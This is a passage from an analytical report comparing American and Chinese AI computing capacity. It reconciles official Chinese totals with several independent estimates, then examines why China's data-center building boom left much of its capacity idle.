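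The 1.6 million figure seems physically possible. At Horinger's ratio of computing to power, that much computing would need 3.3 GW, about a sixth of the IT capacity that the IEA estimates for China.

The conversion could still be too high by a factor of two. Nvidia advertises a speed of nearly two PFLOPS for the H100 at FP16, which assumes that half of the numbers in a calculation are zeros and that the chip can skip them. If Chinese officials add up advertised speeds like this one, 1,590 EFLOPS is closer to 800,000 H100 equivalents. Tao reports that IDC forecast 1,037 EFLOPS for the end of 2025, about a third below the official total. The gap could mean that China built faster than IDC expected or that officials counted more generously.

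The conversion also ignores memory. The H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market under the US export rules, does about 30% as much arithmetic as an H100 but has slightly faster memory. Three or four H20s therefore count as one H100 in the official total, but together they can do far more than one H100 on inference jobs limited by memory speed. By contrast, the total overstates what chips with fast arithmetic and slow memory can do on these jobs.

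The official total also leaves out networking, which large training runs depend on. Global Times reports that China had 42 large intelligent computing clusters at the end of 2025, but the national total also includes chips outside them. Experts told Che that Chinese hardware of different brands is difficult to configure together, especially in clusters of more than 10,000 GPUs, and local governments had often favored domestic chips in their projects. The official total counts all of these chips at full speed, including any that have never run a customer's job.

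## How large is the gap when AI chips are counted?

The United States has about twice as much data-center power as China but at least five times as much AI computing capacity. Most estimates from 2026 put the American lead in AI computing between seven and nine to one. Some of the groups behind these estimates list the AI data centers they can find, while others trace chips from their makers to their buyers.

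### Known AI supercomputers

The most detailed public list of AI supercomputers is the dataset for *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. Pilz and colleagues searched the web, company announcements, the TOP500 ranking and Epoch AI's database of notable AI models. For each system, they looked up the number and type of chips, the starting date, the owner and the location. They included systems that had AI chips on a single campus and, when they started, reached at least 1 percent of the performance of the world's leading AI supercomputer.

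That threshold rises quickly, because the leading system's performance doubles about every nine months. In March 2025 the leader was the first Colossus system in Memphis, with 200,000 Nvidia chips, so a new system needed the equivalent of about 2,000 H100s to qualify. CAICT's list of Chinese AI computing centers includes those with at least 500 chips, and the smaller ones would not have qualified.

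The list has about 500 systems that started operating between 2019 and early 2025. The country shares are based on 470 systems, including some that started before 2019. The United States hosts about 75 percent of their combined performance, five times China's share of about 15 percent. Each system is counted in the country where it is located.

Pilz and colleagues estimate that their list covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer performance. Coverage is best for the machines that matter most to AI developers, and the list includes about half of the systems used for the 25 largest known training runs. They consider the country shares broadly representative, but that holds only if the missing 80 to 90 percent is distributed among countries in about the same way, which cannot be checked from the list. Some of the missing computing is certainly American, because Google publishes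 very little about where it puts its own chips.

Epoch AI, which maintains the list, reported the same shares in May 2025. Each entry has a certainty rating and notes on the evidence, but many entries for planned sites are rough. For example, Epoch AI inferred 300,000 chips from the 700 megawatts announced for a site near Atlanta that OpenAI and Microsoft plan to use.

There is less evidence on China. In a note on AI infrastructure that uses Epoch AI's data, the Federal Reserve (2026), the US central bank, advised readers to treat the Chinese figures as lower bounds, because the data include only verified systems and China publishes little. The note's chart of planned expansion omits China.

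Epoch AI also tracks the largest AI data centers. By July 2026 it had found more than 60 operating or under construction, with a combined capacity of about 12 million H100 equivalents, or 27 percent of the world's deployed AI computing. Only three are in China (Liang 2026, *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*).

### Chips by destination

Counting chips avoids the problem of finding data centers, which companies can keep quiet about. Every chip has a maker, and most cross a border. Epoch AI combined customs records from around the world with estimates of domestic production to work out where AI chips ended up. Its *Geopolitics of AI* reports that since 2022, 72 percent of AI computing has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including the chips that China makes itself, a ratio of about seven to one.

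The American share has been rising. An investor newsletter, Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, repeats Epoch AI's yearly figures:

| Period | US share of newly supplied AI computing |
|---|---|
| 2022 to 2024, each year | 60–63% |
| 2025 | about 72% |
| First half of 2026 | 78% |

China received 18 percent of the chips but less than 10 percent of the computing power, so the average chip that went to China had only about half the computing power of the average chip that went elsewhere. Counting chips would make China's share of the computing power look nearly twice as large as it is.

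Customs data are also incomplete, and a country's total can depend on whose records the analyst uses. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the mismatch consistent with smuggling.

Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) found a similar American share in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, more than 70 percent of the world's deployed FLOPS in September 2025.

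### Chips by owner

The gap is wider when chips are counted by the home country of the company that owns them, partly because American companies own many chips in Europe and Asia. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned about 71 percent of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. All Chinese companies together owned just over 5 percent, so the five American companies had 13 or 14 times as much.

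The 5 percent figure also leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, roughly a third of all the computing in the country. China's total would then be about 2 million, including about 1.3 million bought through official channels.

If 1.3 million H100 equivalents are just over 5 percent of the world's AI computing, the world had about 25 million at the end of 2025. China's 2 million would be about 8 percent of that, and the lead of the five American companies would fall to about nine to one. The lead would be 11 to one with the lowest smuggling estimate and six to one with the highest, still well above the two-to-one ratio in electricity.

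### The official Chinese total

The Chinese government's figure for the end of 2025, 1,590 EFLOPS, converts to about 1.6 million H100 equivalents, about a fifth less than Epoch AI's estimate of 2 million. The official total may omit smuggled chips that their owners do not report. Epoch AI's total probably omits some Chinese chips, such as those from Alibaba's subsidiary T-Head, because its sales database covers only Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei.

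In April 2026, Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, made a third estimate of about 2.7 million H100 equivalents by adding up chip shipments, reported smuggling, domestic production and the foreign cloud computing that Chinese companies rent. More than a third of that was rented abroad, which leaves less than 1.8 million inside China.

A ChinaTalk colleague then approached the question from the demand side, without knowing Zakaria's result. The steps appear in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*:

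1. Running all of China's AI services, from chatbots to surveillance, would keep about 237,000 H100 equivalents busy around the clock.
2. If chips used for inference are busy 55 percent of the time, China needs about 431,000 of them.
3. Training adds about 128,000, for a total of about 558,000.
4. If only 20 percent of all the chips in the country's fleet are working at any moment, the fleet is 558,000 ÷ 0.20, or about 2.8 million.

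The match with 2.7 million is weaker support than it looks, because the last step uses an assumed percentage. The analyst thought anything from 10 to 30 percent was possible, which gives a fleet of 1.9 to 5.6 million. The supply-side count is better evidence.

Three estimates of the AI computing inside China around the end of 2025 lie between 1.6 and 2 million H100 equivalents. They are not fully independent, since Epoch AI and ChinaTalk both draw on shipment data and reports of smuggling, but the Chinese government had no part in either. The agreement suggests that the official figure is about right and makes it less likely that officials used the doubled speeds Nvidia advertises for calculations with many zeros. If they did, the official total would be only 800,000 H100 equivalents.

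The world total for the same date is less certain than China's. The ownership figures imply 25 million H100 equivalents, but a database that Epoch AI published on January 8, 2026 showed more than 15 million, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. One likely reason for the difference is that the database did not yet include all the chips delivered in late 2025, when sales were growing very fast.

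The July 2026 count of large sites supports the higher number. If 12 million H100 equivalents were 27 percent of the world total, that total was about 44 million. Epoch AI finds that the world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, or about 1.6-fold in half a year, so a total of 44 million in July implies about 27 million at the end of 2025.

| Date | Official Chinese total (H100 equivalents) | Epoch AI's world total | China's share |
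|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 1.6 million | over 15 million (published in January) | at most 11% |
| End of 2025 | 1.6 million | about 25 million (implied by ownership) | about 6% |
| Mid-2026 | 2.2 million | about 44 million (implied by large sites) | about 5% |

By the government's own count, China has about 5% to 11% of the world's AI computing, compared with about 25% of the world's data-center power.

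### Estimates for late 2026

The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, published a larger estimate of China's total in the autumn of 2026. According to *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian news report by ServerNews, the institute estimates that China has access to 4.6 million H100 equivalents, including domestic chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and about 1 million rented through foreign clouds. Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* reports that, by the institute's estimate, nearly a quarter of the total comes from remote access and another fifth from smuggling.

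The later date explains much of the difference from the ChinaTalk figure, since the official Chinese total grew by more than a third in the first half of 2026. If the United States had 72 percent of the world's 44 million H100 equivalents in July, it had about 32 million, seven times the institute's figure for China. This comparison favors China, because the American figure is a few months older and the Chinese one includes rented chips.

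The institute puts the American lead in computing for training much higher, at about 16 to one. One plausible reason is that training needs thousands of advanced chips in one place, and many of China's chips are in smaller or slower clusters. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* notes that the chips Chinese companies rent abroad are in much larger clusters than those built with domestic chips.

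*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026), written for the research organization Forethought, uses a nine-to-one ratio for AI computing as a whole.

| Estimate | What it compares | Date | US lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilz and colleagues | Known AI supercomputers, by location | March 2025 | 5 to 1 |
| Epoch AI | Chips supplied since 2022, by destination | June 2026 | 7 to 1 |
| Epoch AI | Five US companies and all Chinese owners, without smuggled chips | End of 2025 | 13 or 14 to 1 |
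| Epoch AI | The same, with the median smuggling estimate | End of 2025 | 9 to 1 |
| Institute for Progress and Epoch AI | Computing in the US and computing China can use | Mid to late 2026 | 7 to 1 |
| Parrack | AI computing | October 2026 | 9 to 1 |
| Institute for Progress, in ServerNews | Computing for training | Autumn 2026 | 16 to 1 |

### Power at AI sites

*AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (Xie, Bistline and colleagues, 2026) measures capacity in watts, as the IEA does, but counts only AI data centers. Xie and colleagues compiled an inventory of 9,946 data centers from operators' websites, government and utility records, and other public sources. They examined 451 that looked relevant to AI and found direct evidence of AI equipment or infrastructure built for AI at 181.

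They then trained a model on those 181 sites to recognize other likely AI sites from physical features such as total power, power per rack and liquid cooling. Confirmed sites count in full, while borderline sites count in proportion to how often they pass the test when the researchers randomly vary the evidence.

The result for 2024 is 13.8 GW of AI-oriented data-center capacity worldwide, of which 9.2 GW, or 67 percent, was in the United States. These data centers used 57.2 TWh of electricity, including 38.0 TWh in the United States.

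The study's figures give a rough upper limit on the electricity Chinese AI sites used in 2024. The sites would emit 7.0 million tonnes of greenhouse gases in 2030, 2.6 times as much as in 2024, so they emitted about 2.7 million tonnes in 2024. Each kilowatt-hour would cause 461 grams of emissions in 2030. If emissions per kilowatt-hour were at least that high in 2024, the sites used at most 6 TWh that year. The American lead in AI electricity use would then be more than six to one, before accounting for any difference in chip quality.

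The Chinese sites' 6 TWh is only about 6 percent of the 102 TWh that the IEA estimates for all Chinese data centers in 2024, while the American sites' 38 TWh is 21 percent of the US total. Xie and colleagues count the whole load of any site that has some AI equipment, which raises the American figure. But the Chinese figure is low enough to suggest that they missed a lot in China.

### Why counts may miss Chinese sites

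The method of Xie and colleagues depends on what operators and governments disclose. When they found no public evidence of AI at a site, they labeled it "unresolved" rather than concluding that it had none. An unresolved site still adds nothing to the AI total unless its physical features pass the model's test. If two buildings were identical but only the one in Texas had a press release about its AI use, it could be counted while the one in Guizhou was left out.

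Chinese operators disclose less than American ones, partly because some of the largest companies are unlisted and because anyone using smuggled chips wants to hide them. A search that starts in English will also miss many Chinese documents.

There is direct evidence that the inventory is too small. Xie and colleagues expect, based on public plans, that China will have 2.5 GW of AI-oriented capacity in 2030. But by the end of 2025 the Chinese government had already counted enough AI computing to need about 3.3 GW, at Horinger's ratio of computing to power. ByteDance alone will have about 5.3 GW of data-center capacity of all kinds in China by the end of 2026, according to SemiAnalysis.

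Undercounting matters most for estimates based on lists of sites. If Pilz and colleagues had found American machines at twice the rate of Chinese ones, correcting for this would raise China's figure from 15 to 30, against America's 75, and cut the American lead from five to one to 2.5 to one. But estimates from chip sales and trade do not depend on finding sites, and they show a larger American lead than the site lists do, so missing Chinese sites probably explain little of the gap.

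### What a Chinese chip delivers

American data centers run mainly on the newest Nvidia chips and on chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. Chinese data centers use a mix of older or restricted Nvidia chips and domestic ones. Goldman Sachs expected domestic chips to pass 50 percent of shipments in China in 2026.

Its July 2026 report on Chinese AI computing found that domestic chips provide 10 to 30 percent as much computing per watt as imported chips and cost two to four times as much per unit of computing. It also estimated that a server with Huawei's Ascend 910B or 910C chips produces a sixth to a third as many tokens a day as one with Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 made for China. (Tokens are the pieces of text, roughly a word or less, that a language model reads and writes.) The Taiwanese news site UDN reported these figures in *陸資料中心容量世界第二 字節占比超過20%成最大租戶*.

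An operator would therefore need 3.3 to 10 GW of Chinese chips to match 1 GW of imported ones, and $20 billion to $40 billion of Chinese chips to match $10 billion of imported ones. China can make up for poor efficiency by supplying more electricity, which it has in abundance. The extra cost is harder to avoid because factories must make more chips to provide the same amount of computing.

Epoch AI's estimates for individual sites provide a partial check on Goldman Sachs's range and are more favorable to Huawei. Horinger has about 40 percent as much computing per megawatt as Colossus 2 and about 70 percent as much as the first Colossus. The bank may have used newer imported chips in its comparison or measured useful output rather than peak speed, and the H800 comparison suggests that Ascend chips perform worse in use than their specifications suggest.

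The two sources agree on cost. Epoch AI estimates that Horinger cost $6.4 billion, or about $79,000 per H100 equivalent. The first Colossus had 200,000 chips and about $7 billion of hardware, or $35,000 per chip. Horinger's figure is about 2.3 times as high, but it covers total capital cost, while the Colossus figure covers only hardware.

### From two to one to seven to one

China has about half as much data-center power as the United States but only a seventh or a ninth of the AI computing. The gap depends on how much power each country has, what share of it goes to AI equipment, and how much computing that equipment provides per watt. The power figures are the IEA's estimates of IT capacity in 2025, which are 39 GW for the United States and 19 GW for China. The other inputs are illustrative assumptions.

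Suppose that AI equipment makes up 30 percent of IT capacity in the United States and 15 percent in China. With 10 percent in other countries, AI's share of the world total would be about 21 percent. That is close to what the IEA's figures suggest for 2025, since accelerated servers used 15 percent of data-center electricity in 2024 and AI data centers grew much faster than the rest. The first two parts give:

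United States: 39 GW × 30 percent = 11.7 GW of AI equipment

China: 19 GW × 15 percent = 2.85 GW of AI equipment

The ratio is now 4.1 to one. For the third part, suppose that half of China's AI power feeds imported chips that are as efficient as the American average, and half feeds Chinese chips with 20 percent of that efficiency, the middle of Goldman Sachs's range. China's average is then:

50 percent × 1 + 50 percent × 0.2 = 0.6

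Dividing 4.1 by 0.6 gives 6.8 to one, close to the seven to one that Epoch AI estimated from chip supplies. Differences in power and AI share each account for a factor of about 2, and the difference in chips accounts for about 1.7.

The absolute numbers are also roughly right. At 1,000 H100 equivalents per megawatt for American equipment and 600 for Chinese, the example gives the United States 11.7 million and China 1.7 million. The Chinese figure is very close to the official total. The American figure is about 72 percent of 16 million, which fits the lower of the two world totals for the end of 2025. If the world total were 25 million, the American share would be 18 million, and AI equipment would have to fill about 46 percent of the United States' IT capacity.

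Other assumptions give quite different results.

| Case | US AI share | China's AI share | Ratio of AI power | China's computing per watt (US = 1) | Ratio of AI computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal AI shares | 25% | 25% | 2.1 | 0.6 | 3.4 to 1 |
| Larger Chinese AI share | 30% | 20% | 3.1 | 0.6 | 5.1 to 1 |
| Main example | 30% | 15% | 4.1 | 0.6 | 6.8 to 1 |
| Mostly Chinese chips | 30% | 15% | 4.1 | 0.4 | 10.3 to 1 |
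| AI shares from Xie and colleagues | 21% | 6% | 7.2 | 0.6 | 12.0 to 1 |

In the fourth case, three-quarters of China's AI power goes to domestic chips. The first case shows that worse chips alone cannot widen the gap from two to one to five to one unless domestic chips dominate. The United States must also devote a larger share of its data centers to AI than China does. That is plausible, because American cloud companies have spent far more on AI chips than Chinese companies have, but nobody publishes the AI share of each country's data centers, and that share is the weakest number in the calculation.

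The main example probably overstates China's computing capacity slightly in one respect. It treats China's imported chips as equal to the American average, although many are older models or versions, such as the H20, that Nvidia slowed down to satisfy the export rules.

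## How did China's building boom leave capacity idle?

The counts of watts and chips given so far include machines that nobody uses. From 2022, Chinese local governments, telecom companies and private speculators built data centers faster than they found customers, and by the spring of 2024 government researchers were warning of a glut. Press reports have since put the unused share of new capacity as high as 80 percent. China did have a surplus, but none of the widely quoted percentages measures idle AI chips.

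### Eastern Data, Western Computing

Most of China's people and internet companies are near the east coast, while much of its cheap land and its best sites for wind and solar power are in the north and west. In 2021 the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, decided to steer new data centers toward computing hubs. Early in 2022 the government approved hubs in eight regions and launched the program as "Eastern Data, Western Computing." Four of the hubs serve the areas around Beijing, Shanghai, Guangzhou and Chengdu. The other four are in Inner Mongolia, Guizhou, Gansu and Ningxia, where power is cheap.

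China Telecom's cloud division (2022) said its centers in Inner Mongolia and Guizhou would store backups and run non-urgent analyses, while those near the big cities would handle video, online shopping and other services that need quick responses.

Empty racks were already a problem. Wang Jiandong of the State Information Center, a government research body, told the China Securities Journal (2022) that the program was started partly to fill vacant data centers in central and western China. The NDRC's plan for the hubs (2021) had also warned against everyone rushing in at once and upsetting the balance of supply and demand.

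Cities still rushed to build data centers. In Qingyang, a small city in Gansu, developers started seven projects worth nearly 2 billion yuan (about $280 million) in the first half of 2022. The city planned to add 150,000 standard racks by the end of 2023, enough to hold 375 MW of equipment, more than twice the IT power of Huawei's Horinger site. Provinces outside the program also built data centers. Shaanxi, which has cheap electricity but no hub, built 22 large ones, partly in the hope of becoming a hub, according to *Abundant electricity isn't enough*, an article in the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's The Strategist.

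### The rush after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and its more capable model GPT-4 in March 2023. Chinese companies then raced to buy AI chips and build data centers to house them. *Can China's Unused Data Centers Get a Second Life?*, a commentary on the Shanghai-based news site Sixth Tone, says the boom peaked in late 2023 and early 2024, with over 500 new projects announced in those months. The news site TechSpot, summarizing an MIT Technology Review investigation, gives the same number for all of 2023 and 2024 and reports that at least 150 projects were finished by the end of 2024.

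The usual business plan was to buy servers with Nvidia chips and rent them to companies training AI models. State investment in computing centers then rose from 2.4 billion yuan in 2023 to 24.7 billion in 2024, according to government procurement documents reviewed by Reuters (2025).

In April 2024 Shan Zhiguang, a director at the State Information Center, was already warning that many places were building to suit their suppliers' sales plans, and that China still had few popular applications that needed so much computing. By September, Data Center Knowledge's *China’s Hectic AI Rollout Has Left Data Centers Idling* (2024) cited Chinese press investigations that found excess capacity, unskilled operators and overestimated demand.

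Rents then fell. MIT Technology Review reported in March 2025 that the monthly rent for a server with eight H100 chips had dropped from a peak of around 180,000 yuan to about 75,000. That is a drop from about $4.30 to $1.80 per chip per hour. Part of the drop reflects the age of the H100, whose rents also fell outside China as Nvidia shipped more chips. But owners who had bought at the peak now earned less than half of what they had expected. One of them told the magazine, "Everyone seems to be selling, but there aren't many buyers."

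Governments also pulled out of projects. Reuters counted 11 cancellations in 2023 and over 100 in the following 18 months. But building continued, with state investment reaching 12.4 billion yuan in roughly the first half of 2025, about the same pace as in 2024. Most of it went to Xinjiang, in the far west.

### Three figures for idleness

The lowest of the three well-known figures is the State Information Center's, from 2024, which Che reports as a CPU use rate below 5 percent on "privately-held servers." It comes from a study of the public cloud, or computing rented over the internet, so these are probably servers that organizations keep for themselves. The figure is a true utilization rate, but it covers ordinary processors in company server rooms, which are mostly idle in every country. The IEA assumes their average utilization is below 20 percent. The Chinese figure is lower still, but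 it probably has little to do with China's construction of AI data centers.

Reuters reported the second figure, 20 to 30 percent, in July 2025, citing four unnamed sources. It seems to describe the computing centers that local governments backed. Reuters does not define "utilisation," a word Chinese officials use differently from engineers. A glossary from the Beijing city government defines a data center's utilization rate as racks in use divided by total racks, which is the take-up rate.

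A hypothetical center could fall in the 20 to 30 percent range on one definition and outside it on others. Customers have filled half of its racks. The chips in those racks are running jobs 60 percent of the time, and while they run they do 40 percent of the arithmetic they are rated for. The operator could truthfully report any of these figures:

racks filled: 50 percent

all planned chips running a job, on average: 50 percent × 60 percent = 30 percent

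arithmetic done, as a share of the maximum: 30 percent × 40 percent = 12 percent

A figure of 20 to 30 percent is very poor if the sources meant rack take-up, which CAICT put at nearly 60 percent nationally at the end of 2023. It is mediocre if they meant load. The Strategist repeats the figure for western data centers and compares it with the official goal of 60 percent. That goal is for take-up, so the comparison is valid only if the sources also meant take-up.

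The third figure is the most widely repeated. MIT Technology Review, citing the Chinese outlets Jiazi Guangnian and 36Kr, wrote that up to 80 percent of China's newly built computing resources were unused. That is an upper limit, but many later articles omit "up to." The figure may also not be independent of the second one, because 80 percent unused means 20 percent used, and both could come from the same industry estimate.

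National statistics cannot settle whether new data centers have a severe glut. China had over 8.1 million standard racks at the end of 2023 and, according to the National Data Administration (2025), over 9 million a year later. If 60 percent of the older racks were full and 80 percent of the 0.9 million new ones were empty, 5.04 million racks would be full, or 56 percent of the total. A severe glut in new buildings would thus lower the national take-up rate by only about four points, well within the uncertainty of CAICT's estimate.

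| Figure | Machines | What it measures | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5% in use | CPUs, probably in organizations' own servers | Load | State Information Center, in Che |
| 20–30% in use | Computing centers, many of them state-backed | Unclear | Four unnamed sources, in Reuters |
| Up to 80% unused | New computing capacity | Unclear | Chinese press, in MIT Technology Review |
| Nearly 60% filled | All data centers, end of 2023 | Take-up | CAICT |

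### What a normal rate looks like

A fully booked cluster of AI chips still runs far below its rated speed, because the chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Engineers measure this with model FLOPS utilization, the arithmetic a training run uses divided by the theoretical maximum. CAICT surveyed Chinese operators for a November 2025 report and concluded that 40 to 50 percent is a fairly good result, though a few had passed 50 percent under special conditions.

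Customers who rent chips often leave them idle as well. Fang Lei, chairman of the computing company DataCanvas, told the China Securities Journal (2026) that most customers other than makers of large models can hardly keep a GPU busy more than 20 percent of the time with a single application. Fang sells computing by the amount used rather than by the month, so the claim helps his business, but the reasoning is sound. A firm that needs a chip for an hour each morning but rents it around the clock will use it about 4 percent of the time.

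Factory utilization is a poor yardstick for data centers, although people often use it. Chinese industry ran at 76.2 percent of capacity in the last quarter of 2024, according to the National Bureau of Statistics' *Industrial Capacity Utilization Rate in the Fourth Quarter of 2024*. A factory can store what it makes at night and sell it later, but a data center needs spare machines for its busiest hour because it cannot store computing.

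The better evidence of a glut is that owners sold chips at a loss, local governments canceled projects, and the central government restricted new ones. Even CAICT, a ministry think tank, acknowledged in its November 2025 report that usage varied widely among AI computing centers, and that those led by local governments and state-owned investors had the most room to improve. Some centers were busy, including an AI supercomputing center in Ningbo, on the east coast, where usage was above 80 percent according to the report.

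### Far from the customers

The Strategist and others blame distance for much of the trouble. Light takes about 7.5 milliseconds to travel through 1,500 kilometers of fiber, and every switch and detour adds to that. Officials launched the program with the goal of a delay of at most 20 milliseconds by 2025. CAICT reports that links between the hubs had basically met this target by early 2025, but a project manager told Reuters that many individual sites, especially remote ones, had not. Both accounts can be true, because a data center can have a slow connection to its own hub even when the links between hubs are fast.

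Delay matters a great deal for stock trading or payments but less for AI. CAICT puts the acceptable delay at about 50 milliseconds for a chatbot, 100 for a talking robot and 200 for generating images or video. A well-connected center in Inner Mongolia could therefore serve chatbot users in Shanghai, and The Strategist overstates the problem by treating western sites as unfit for inference.

Remote sites had a more basic weakness, which is that cheap electricity saves a customer very little. The Strategist gives power prices as low as 0.19 yuan per kilowatt-hour in the west and as high as 0.43 in parts of the east. Take an AI chip that needs 2 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling, and runs all 730 hours of a month:

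2 kW × 730 hours × 0.24 yuan = about 350 yuan a month

In early 2025, after rents had fallen, the same chip rented for about 9,400 yuan a month, so the largest plausible saving on power was under 4 percent of the rent. Customers had to weigh that saving against the cost of moving data across the country and the drawbacks of working with a site that had trouble hiring skilled staff.

### Too small to train large models

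Companies rented AI chips in 2023 mainly to train their own models, which takes large clusters. Meta, for example, used about 16,000 H100s for 54 days to train Llama 3, according to CAICT. Many local governments instead built centers of around 100 PFLOPS, roughly equivalent to 100 H100s. Such a center would need nearly 24 years to do the same computation, even if the model could fit in the center's memory.

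Small centers are good for fine-tuning, which adjusts a finished model for a particular job such as answering questions about insurance. CAICT estimates that fine-tuning accounts for about 90 percent of training jobs, but that the first, large-scale stage of training uses 90 to 99 percent of the computing. A town with 100 PFLOPS could therefore expect many potential customers who each needed very little computing. It could also offer inference, but few Chinese companies had AI products with many users in 2023 and early 2024.

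Operators cannot easily fix this by linking small centers. During training, the chips must exchange results many times a minute, so a slow link leaves them all idle. Two tests suggest that distant sites can still train a model together efficiently. China Unicom, a state telephone company, trained a model across sites 300 kilometers apart and kept over 95 percent of the performance of a single cluster. China Mobile, another state telephone company, reported 98 percent for a model with 70 billion parameters. Both used the fastest available network equipment, which would cost far too much for hundreds of scattered sites.

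### Chips that do not work together

Most of the world's AI software relies on CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and engineers must adapt it before it runs on Huawei's chips. Chips from other Chinese makers need their own adaptations. A center that has bought three brands has in effect three small data centers, each with its own software and list of models that run well.

Local governments' preference for domestic hardware made the mixture worse. A former manager at the AI company SenseTime told Che that domestic chips worked only with certain models, so a company that wanted to use a foreign model had to look for Nvidia chips elsewhere. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025), a study of Chinese industrial policy, found that developers had trained fewer than ten models on Huawei hardware by mid-2025.

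Even a large center could have slow chips. China Mobile's center in Harbin, in the far northeast, has 18,000 domestic AI chips, enough for serious training. CAICT gives its speed as 6.93 EFLOPS, or about 385 trillion operations per second per chip, roughly 40 percent of an H100's speed.

### Operators who knew how to build

Running a large cluster is harder than building one. If each AI chip fails once in five years on average, a cluster of 10,000 chips has five or six failures a day, and any of them can stop the whole training job until staff replace the part and restart from the last saved copy. An experienced team automates most of this. CAICT said the industry had put construction first and neglected operations, though it thought this was changing.

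Financial incentives also encouraged construction. A new data center adds to a province's investment and output as soon as builders start work, whether or not anyone rents it. Local governments offered subsidies, cheap rent, tax breaks and housing to attract projects. Investors assumed that government offices and state-owned firms would become customers, a project manager at a server company told Reuters.

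The western hubs also couldn't make eastern customers use them. In 2022 Wang Jiandong proposed that eastern and western cities share the tax revenue and economic output from projects that moved west. Without such a deal, an eastern city that sent its computing to Gansu lost both. Many eastern cities instead built their own centers and offered customers more generous subsidies than the west did.

### Cheaper models

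In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model anyone could download that performed about as well as OpenAI's best public model at a small fraction of the cost. Many companies then stopped training their own models and adapted DeepSeek's. Sixth Tone, citing the Chinese newspaper Economic Observer, reports that 144 companies registered with the authorities in 2024 to develop large language models, and that only a tenth were still investing heavily in training afterward.

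Sixth Tone gives DeepSeek's success too much weight by treating it as the turning point. Shan's warning came nine months before DeepSeek released R1, and the press was describing idle centers four months before the release. R1 reduced the demand for training, which the new centers had counted on, but it also gave small centers a service to sell. A county-level center at Lichuan, in the mountains of Hubei, installed DeepSeek's models in February 2025, and customers had taken up over 80 percent of its capacity within three months, according to CAICT.

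### Fewer new projects, and help for customers

The central government first tried to restrict building. In July 2024 officials published an action plan for greener data centers, which set a national take-up target of at least 60 percent by the end of 2025. That target was modest, since CAICT's estimate for 2023 was already close to 60 percent. Officials set a stricter rule for cities, telling them not to plan more large data centers if those they had opened at least a year earlier were less than half full.

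In 2025 the NDRC began a nationwide assessment, tightened its review of projects planned after March 20, and barred local governments from taking part in small computing projects. A person familiar with the review told Reuters that developers would need to show a signed agreement with a buyer and meet a minimum utilization ratio. Xi Jinping, China's leader, asked at a party meeting whether every province really had to develop AI, computing power and electric cars.

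Since 2023 many cities have also made computing cheaper to use by issuing compute vouchers that pay part of a customer's bill. The vouchers subsidize use instead of construction, but the sums are small. Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, sets aside 50 million yuan a year for them, according to China Information News (2026). The city claims 125 EFLOPS of computing capacity, nearly all of it for AI. If that is an FP16 figure and the chips rented at early-2025 H100 prices, a year's use would cost over 13 billion yuan, and the vouchers would cover about 0.4 percent of it.

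In November 2025 local governments began to cut electricity bills by up to half for data centers that used Chinese chips, which use much more power for the same work. The Strategist calls the cuts further evidence of weak demand, but a simpler explanation is that the government wanted companies to buy Chinese chips despite their higher power use.

None of this reversed the move west. Ma (2026), in *Are Data Centers the Solution to China’s Renewables Excess Capacity?*, points out that China's energy plan for 2026 to 2030 treats computing as a new source of electricity demand, and that officials want to connect data centers directly to wind and solar farms. Regions such as Inner Mongolia and Ningxia have more wind and solar power than their grids can use.

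### A national market for spare computing

The most ambitious response is a network that would let any customer buy spare capacity anywhere in the country. The industry ministry has been working on it with the three state telephone companies. Chen Yili, an engineer at CAICT, told a conference in June 2025 that public computing centers should have standard connections nationwide by 2028. Users would state how much computing they needed without having to know which chips supplied it.

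A government construction plan for the network describes one national node, with regional nodes below it and others for particular industries. In outline it works like this:

1. A data center registers its spare capacity, and the system gives that capacity an identification code in a standard format.
2. The operator connects its machines through a common software interface, so that the node can see what is available.
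3. A customer enters a request, and the node recommends a center and a route for the data.
4. The customer pays, and the node sends over the job and monitors it.

The first ten provinces and cities connected their local platforms to a national platform in August 2025 (Zhu, 2025, *First 10 Provinces Connect to China's National Computing Power Platform*). They included places with strong demand, such as Shanghai and Zhejiang, and places with spare energy, such as Shanxi and Qinghai. Agencies seem to run more than one national platform, and the published results come from one that the National Data Administration calls a trial and verification platform. By mid-2026, that platform monitored 1,129 facilities and could schedule 110 EFLOPS, according to Global Times.

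The platform could therefore direct at most about 7 percent of China's 1,590 EFLOPS of intelligent computing. It monitored a larger share of sites, up to 16 percent of the licensed computing centers, which Chen put at 7,000 or more. If all the monitored sites contributed, each offered about 97 PFLOPS on average, or fewer than 100 H100 equivalents. Large internet companies have little reason to hand over their best clusters, and the platform probably holds mostly small centers that had trouble finding customers.

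The 110 EFLOPS is also the amount the platform can assign, not necessarily the amount customers have bought. Sales figures exist for a few cities, including Wuxi, near Shanghai. By the time of CAICT's November 2025 report, Wuxi's platform had gathered 3,555 PFLOPS from 20 computing centers, served 17 companies and sold 24 million yuan of computing in total. At early-2025 H100 rents, 3,555 PFLOPS would bring in about 33 million yuan a month. Wuxi's chips are probably slower and cheaper to rent than H100s, and their owners also sell directly to customers, but the platform had clearly sold only a small part of their capacity.

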